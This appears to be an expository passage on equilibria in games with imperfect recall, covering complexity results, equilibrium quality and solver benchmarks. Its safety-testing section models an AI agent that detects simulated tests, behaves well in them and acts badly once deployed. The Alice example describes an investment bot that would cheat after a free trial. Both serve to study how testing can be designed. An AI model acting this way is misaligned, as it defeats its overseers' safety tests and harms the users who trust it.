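Under perfect recall, it is enough for the sequential concept to consider one-time deviations, because a player's possible gains add up. If she makes at most m decisions and cannot gain more than ε/m by changing any one of them, wherever she is in the game, she cannot gain more than ε by changing them all. This argument fails for the forgetful shooter, who can gain only by changing both her choices together.

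### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

The existence proof gives no practical method for finding an equilibrium, because the multiselves agent form can be enormous. If a journey can pass the same information set n times, chance picks one of n! orders of agents, and each order starts its own copy of the game. With ten exits, that makes 3,628,800 copies. The problem arises only with absentmindedness, which Carminati and colleagues exclude by assuming that players always know how many actions have come before.

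Tewolde and colleagues (2024) avoid the copies by applying a version of Nash's map directly to the original game. For each action at an information set, they compute the gain from a one-time deviation, measured by the slope of the ex ante payoff, and then adjust the probabilities as before. The points this map leaves unchanged are exactly the multiselves agent equilibria.

An exact equilibrium can involve irrational numbers, such as the policeman's q = 1/√5, so a computer has to look for an approximate one, in which no one-time deviation gains more than a chosen ε. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems in which a fixed-point argument guarantees a solution. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves PPAD-complete problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster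 than a fixed power of the problem's size. But finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game is also PPAD-complete, so forgetting does not put the problem in a harder class, and existing fixed-point methods can be used on it.

Deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is harder. In the approximate version, the task is to distinguish games with an exact Nash equilibrium from games without even an approximate one. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this task is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" It includes NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ also contains problems harder than any in NP.

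The proof combines the penalty shoot-out, which has no Nash equilibrium, with another zero-sum game, G. The goalkeeper first chooses whether to quit, which gives both players 0, or play on. If he plays on, a coin toss decides whether the players enter the shoot-out or G. He can always hold the shooter to 0 in the shoot-out, so he is willing to quit if she can guarantee at least 0 in G. Otherwise he wants to play on, the players may reach the shoot-out, and there is no equilibrium. Deciding whether the combined game has an equilibrium therefore requires deciding whether the shooter can guarantee at least 0 in G, a problem already known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

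Deciding whether an EDT equilibrium exists is equally hard, even in two-player zero-sum games where each player has only one information set and visits it at most four times. The results for approximate solutions are:

| | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Multiselves agent (CDT) equilibrium | Finding one is CLS-complete | Finding one is PPAD-complete |
| EDT equilibrium | Finding one is PLS-complete if the number of actions per information set is bounded | Deciding whether one exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
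| Nash equilibrium | Deciding whether any strategy reaches a target payoff is NP-complete | Deciding whether one exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

PLS contains search problems that a computer can solve by repeatedly moving to a better neighbouring solution until no neighbour is better, though this may take a very long time. CLS contains problems that allow a similar search over a continuous range, and it consists of exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS. For a lone player, a multiselves agent equilibrium is a point where her ex ante payoff doesn't slope upward in any direction she can move. She can find one to moderate precision in polynomial time by repeatedly taking small steps uphill.

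A lone player's best strategy is harder to find, even without absentmindedness, but polynomial-time algorithms exist for some games, such as those in which she loses information only by forgetting her own actions. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) extends these algorithms to a wider class of games by changing the order of actions.

The advantage of the multiselves agent equilibrium also disappears if a player wants a good equilibrium rather than just any equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues proved in a 2023 paper that, even in one-player games, deciding whether some multiselves agent equilibrium reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

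## How good is equilibrium play, and does it suit AI systems that forget?

In a multiselves agent equilibrium, no player gains by a one-time deviation. That gain is the slope of her ex ante payoff as she shifts her probabilities slightly, so the condition can hold at a local minimum of her payoff as well as at a local maximum.

### The worst reply to the policeman

In the chase, the driver continues at each exit with probability p, the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q, and her ex ante payoff is p²q + (1−p)(1−q). The slope in p is

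2pq − (1−q).

At the equilibrium value of q, about 0.45, the slope is zero when p ≈ 0.62. But her payoff curves upwards, so this is its lowest point:

| Driver's strategy, with q ≈ 0.447 | Her ex ante payoff |
|---|---|
| Leaves at once (p = 0) | 0.553 |
| Equilibrium (p ≈ 0.618) | 0.382 |
| Always continues (p = 1) | 0.447 |

Lambert and colleagues do not make this comparison, but the figures follow from the payoffs in their game. The paper gives the player's equilibrium payoff as about 0.342, which is her expected payoff when she is at an exit and might already have passed the first one.

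So the driver's equilibrium strategy is her worst possible reply to the policeman, and she could gain about 0.17 by leaving at every exit. But as the first section showed, it also guarantees her the most, whereas leaving at once earns her nothing if he moves to the first exit. A cautious driver therefore has a good reason to choose p ≈ 0.62, though this isn't why it counts as an equilibrium, since the definition holds his strategy fixed.

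Caution can't justify the other equilibrium, in which the policeman catches the driver every time, but even the strictest of the four concepts allows it. He always waits at the first exit, so her payoff is p². She plays p = 0, where that payoff is lowest but its slope is zero. The chase has only these two equilibria, and in both the driver makes the worst possible reply to the policeman's strategy.

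### Failing to coordinate with oneself

With only one player, the best plan always passes the test, but worse plans can pass it too, even without absentmindedness. Tewolde and colleagues describe a player who chooses left or right, forgets what she chose, and chooses again. Her payoff is 2 if she chooses right twice, 1 if she chooses left twice, and 0 if her choices differ.

Going right twice is best. Going left twice is also an equilibrium, because changing either choice alone produces a mismatch. In a third equilibrium, she goes right with probability 1/3 each time and earns only 2/3 on average.

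If going right twice were worth a million, going left twice would still be an equilibrium, so an equilibrium can be worse than the best plan by any amount. The stricter concepts don't rule out this equilibrium, because even if she must go right with some small probability at each decision, left is still the better response to her other choice. Evidential reasoning doesn't help either, since the two choices belong to different information sets. Two teammates who can't communicate can get stuck in a bad equilibrium in the same way.

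### Who can change the whole plan?

Lambert and colleagues reply that their concepts are meant for a player who can rethink her plan at any time but cannot commit to the new one. They think this fits an organisation whose members share a goal but cannot coordinate. They accept that the concepts may be less relevant for players with more control over their later actions. Their example is the password game in Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, where the multiselves approach does not rule out an arguably unrealistic equilibrium.

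This reply works better if we treat an equilibrium as a prediction of where players might get stuck than if we treat it as advice. Someone who can choose a plan beforehand and remember it has no reason to plan to go left twice.

Halpern and Pass start from a player of that kind. They use an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, retold here with a coin. The player sees how the coin lands, then either stops and receives 2 or goes on. If she goes on, she forgets the result and has to guess it:

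| Coin | Right guess | Wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3 | −6 |
| Tails | 4 | −2 |

Her best plan is to stop after heads, go on after tails and guess tails, which earns 3 on average. The opposite plan, going on only after heads and guessing heads, earns 2.5 but still passes the one-time test. If she also went on after tails, she would guess heads and lose 2, and if she changed only her guess, she would lose 6.

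Halpern and Pass let the player revise several decisions together, as long as she could carry out the resulting plan. This rules out the inferior plan. All their sequential equilibria are Nash equilibria, so their concept also rules out going left twice.

In return, the player has to remember her plan. If the payoffs after tails were also 3 and −6, the two plans would be equally good, and a player who had forgotten which one she chose would not know what to guess. Halpern and Pass suggest that she might prudently stop, whichever way the coin lands. For the same reason, Wei Dai's proposal that a forgetful player should simply recompute the best plan is safe only when there is a single best plan.

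In *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall*, Hillas and Kvasov argue that equilibria can fail to exist because the usual definition lets a player coordinate her choices when she deviates but not when she follows her strategy. For example, the shooter in the penalty shoot-out can deviate to "left twice", but no behavioural strategy lets her randomise between "left twice" and "right twice".

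Lambert and colleagues remove this mismatch by forbidding coordination in deviations. Hillas and Kvasov, like Halpern and Pass, allow coordination in both deviations and strategies. Their players can randomise before the game, but must then remember the result. If the players are absentminded, they randomise among behavioural strategies. Hillas and Kvasov accept that if a player cannot coordinate her choices, the right concept is an equilibrium among separate agents. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what kind of player they are modelling, which the designer can decide when the player is a machine.

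### Why build an AI system that forgets?

A designer can specify exactly what a machine forgets, whereas people forget unpredictably. One reason to make a machine forget is privacy. An AI system that screens blood donors could delete what it learned about everyone it turned away. An inventor who needs funding has to reveal an idea to an investor, who might steal it. An AI agent could instead assess the idea for the investor and then forget it.

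Forgetting is still a good model even when the machine has nothing to delete. Several machines that share a goal but communicate little act like one forgetful player, and so do copies of one system that do not know what the other copies have done.

Programmers also use forgetting to simplify games that are too large to solve. A poker program can ignore unimportant details of earlier play and use the computing power it saves to model the current situation in more detail. Tewolde and colleagues call this a key component of the first programs to play no-limit Texas hold'em at a superhuman level. But this use of forgetting provides little support for the new equilibrium concepts, because programmers choose what to forget so that the simplified game is easy to solve, and they judge the resulting strategy by how well it plays the full game.

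Safety testing is most like the absent-minded driver problem. An agent that can recognise a simulated test can behave well in it and badly in real use. The tester therefore wants tests and real use to look the same to the agent, and wants the agent to forget earlier tests. All the agent's decisions then belong to one information set.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give an example with an agent whose goals conflict with the tester's. In real use, it gets 10 for acting badly and 1 for acting well. If it acts badly in a test, it gets 0 and the tester never deploys it. The tester runs at most two tests. Suppose that each time, the tester runs a test with probability 4/5 and otherwise deploys the agent straight away. If the agent acts well with probability g, its ex ante payoff is

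(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The first bracket is the probability that the agent reaches real use, and the second is its average payoff there. The best choice, g ≈ 0.55, is an equilibrium worth about 2.43. Always acting badly is also an equilibrium, worth 2, because acting well once would usually only get the agent to the next test. A third equilibrium, at g ≈ 0.02, is where the payoff is lowest between the other two.

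Whether the agent chooses g ≈ 0.55 or always acts badly, the probability that the tester deploys it and it then acts badly is only about one in five. It would always act badly in real use if there were no tests, or if it could recognise the tests and so pass them all first.

### Should the agent judge its choices from the start?

A forgetful agent can measure the gain from deviating either at its current point in the game or at the start, and the two measures can differ greatly. Suppose the player who chooses left or right twice now remembers her first choice. She goes left first with a small probability ε, and always goes right second. Once she has gone left, switching her second choice to left would gain her 1. Measured from the start, the same change gains only ε, because she reaches that point with probability ε.

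Tewolde and colleagues (2024) argue that a person may care about the first figure, but that an AI agent or a team should care about the second, since its purpose is to do well overall. Measuring from the start also avoids needing beliefs about situations that never arise. The choice of figure does not change the exact multiselves agent equilibria, but it affects which strategies count as approximate equilibria, which are what computers look for. But mistakes in rare situations hardly count when measured from the start, so a designer who cares about behaviour there needs a stricter test.

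If the ex ante payoff is what matters and the designer can install a complete plan, the best plan seems a better target than an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues agree in their 2026 study that this is the most natural objective, but they look for equilibria because best plans are too hard to compute for large problems. Lambert and colleagues used the limit to one-time deviations to describe what a player could control, while in the 2026 study it makes the computation manageable.

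### Settling for an equilibrium

The 2026 study compares eight methods on 61 one-player problems. Some are tests in simulation like the one above, but with more scenarios and rounds. Others involve privacy, including a version of Battleship in which the agent remembers its hits but forgets its misses. The rest are random game trees. The largest problems have millions of decision points and outcomes.

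Gurobi, a commercial solver, looks for the best plan and, if it finishes, guarantees that its answer is the best within a small tolerance. The other methods look for equilibria. Gradient descent, described in the previous section, takes repeated small steps uphill, and its variant AMSGrad adapts the size of the steps. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. The variant RM+ resets negative totals to zero.

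Tewolde and colleagues ran each equilibrium-finding method from 12 random starting points and reported the median. Most runs had a limit of four hours. These are the results for four of the eight methods:

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it found the best payoff of any method, including ties |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
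| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Regret matching was often much faster than gradient descent. On a random problem with 23 million nodes, basic regret matching took 23 minutes and gradient descent took 3 hours 37 minutes. Regret matching also has no step size to tune, while the researchers tried four settings for gradient descent and 27 for AMSGrad and reported the best. Its advantage over AMSGrad is less clear, since AMSGrad converged more often.

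The results on the quality of equilibria are encouraging but mixed. In six small problems where Gurobi finished, the equilibrium-finding methods listed alongside it also found a best plan. On some random problems, however, Gurobi found better plans even though it ran out of time. In one, its plan was worth 0.72, compared with 0.68 for AMSGrad. Tewolde and colleagues constructed a problem in which both gradient descent and regret matching end up arbitrarily far below the best plan.

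Because these methods move toward higher payoffs, they are unlikely to stop at a low point like the driver's in the chase. They can still stop at the lower of two local maxima, as with going left twice. Every problem in the study has only one player, so the results don't show how well the methods would do against an opponent who adapts.

### What forgetting costs, and when it pays

Forgetting can lead a player to a bad equilibrium, and even her best plan may earn less than it would with memory. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure this loss by dividing a player's payoff with perfect recall by her payoff without it. The driver in the bar would earn 4 if she could remember passing the first exit, but earns only 4/3 without that memory, so the value of recall is 3.

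Forgetting can reduce the best payoff a player can achieve by any factor, however large. In one of the paper's examples, a player must go left in the first half of the rounds and right in the second half, but forgets everything after each round. He would always succeed and get 1 if he could remember. Since he can't, he can do no better than toss a fair coin every time, which gives him a 1 in 1,024 chance of success over ten rounds.

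Forgetting can make a lone player who follows her best plan worse off only if she is absentminded or the game involves chance. Otherwise she can fix the whole sequence of actions in advance. Forgetting alone therefore doesn't hurt the player who goes left twice, because she could have gone right twice despite it.

Berker and colleagues use these two sources of loss to bound the value of recall. In the bar puzzle, the driver can get home with probability at most 1/4 or reach the motel for certain, and each is worth 1. With memory she could get at most 4, so the bound is 4, while the true value is 3.

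They also found that memory can make a lone player's worst multiselves agent equilibrium worse. With more information sets, she can plan a foolish choice at one she never reaches, like the player in the previous section who stops for 1. Requiring a multiselves Nash equilibrium, the concept that Lambert and colleagues put in an appendix, again rules this out.

In games with more than one player, better memory can hurt everyone. Berker and colleagues describe Alice, who is deciding whether to let an investment bot handle her money after a free trial. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, it behaves well, because an attempt to cheat would probably come during the trial and end the deal, so Alice can trust it. A bot with perfect recall would behave well in the trial and then take her money, so she would turn it down, and both would be worse off.

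Forgetting can also improve a player's bargaining position. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2026) adapts the multiselves agent equilibrium to a game in which one side makes offers until a deadline and the other accepts or rejects them. There are two possible deals, and each side prefers a different one. With perfect recall, the responder accepts any offer at the deadline, so the proposer gets her preferred deal at once. But a responder who does not know how many rounds are left can credibly reject a final offer.

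If both sides are patient enough, the game has three types of equilibrium. In the first two, they agree at once, either on the proposer's preferred deal or on the responder's. In the third, the proposer keeps asking for her preferred deal and sometimes gives way in the last round, while the responder accepts her demand with a fixed probability each time. If her preferred deal is worth twice as much to her as the other deal, that probability is one half, so half of all negotiations go beyond the first round, and some end without a deal.

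Wittbrodt proves that these equilibria are the same as those in which the responder commits beforehand to one probability of accepting. Unlike the driver in the chase, the responder therefore never ends up with a poor reply by considering decisions one at a time. The result also extends the model to negotiators who forget nothing, such as a union committee that knows the date but has a fixed mandate about which offers to accept.
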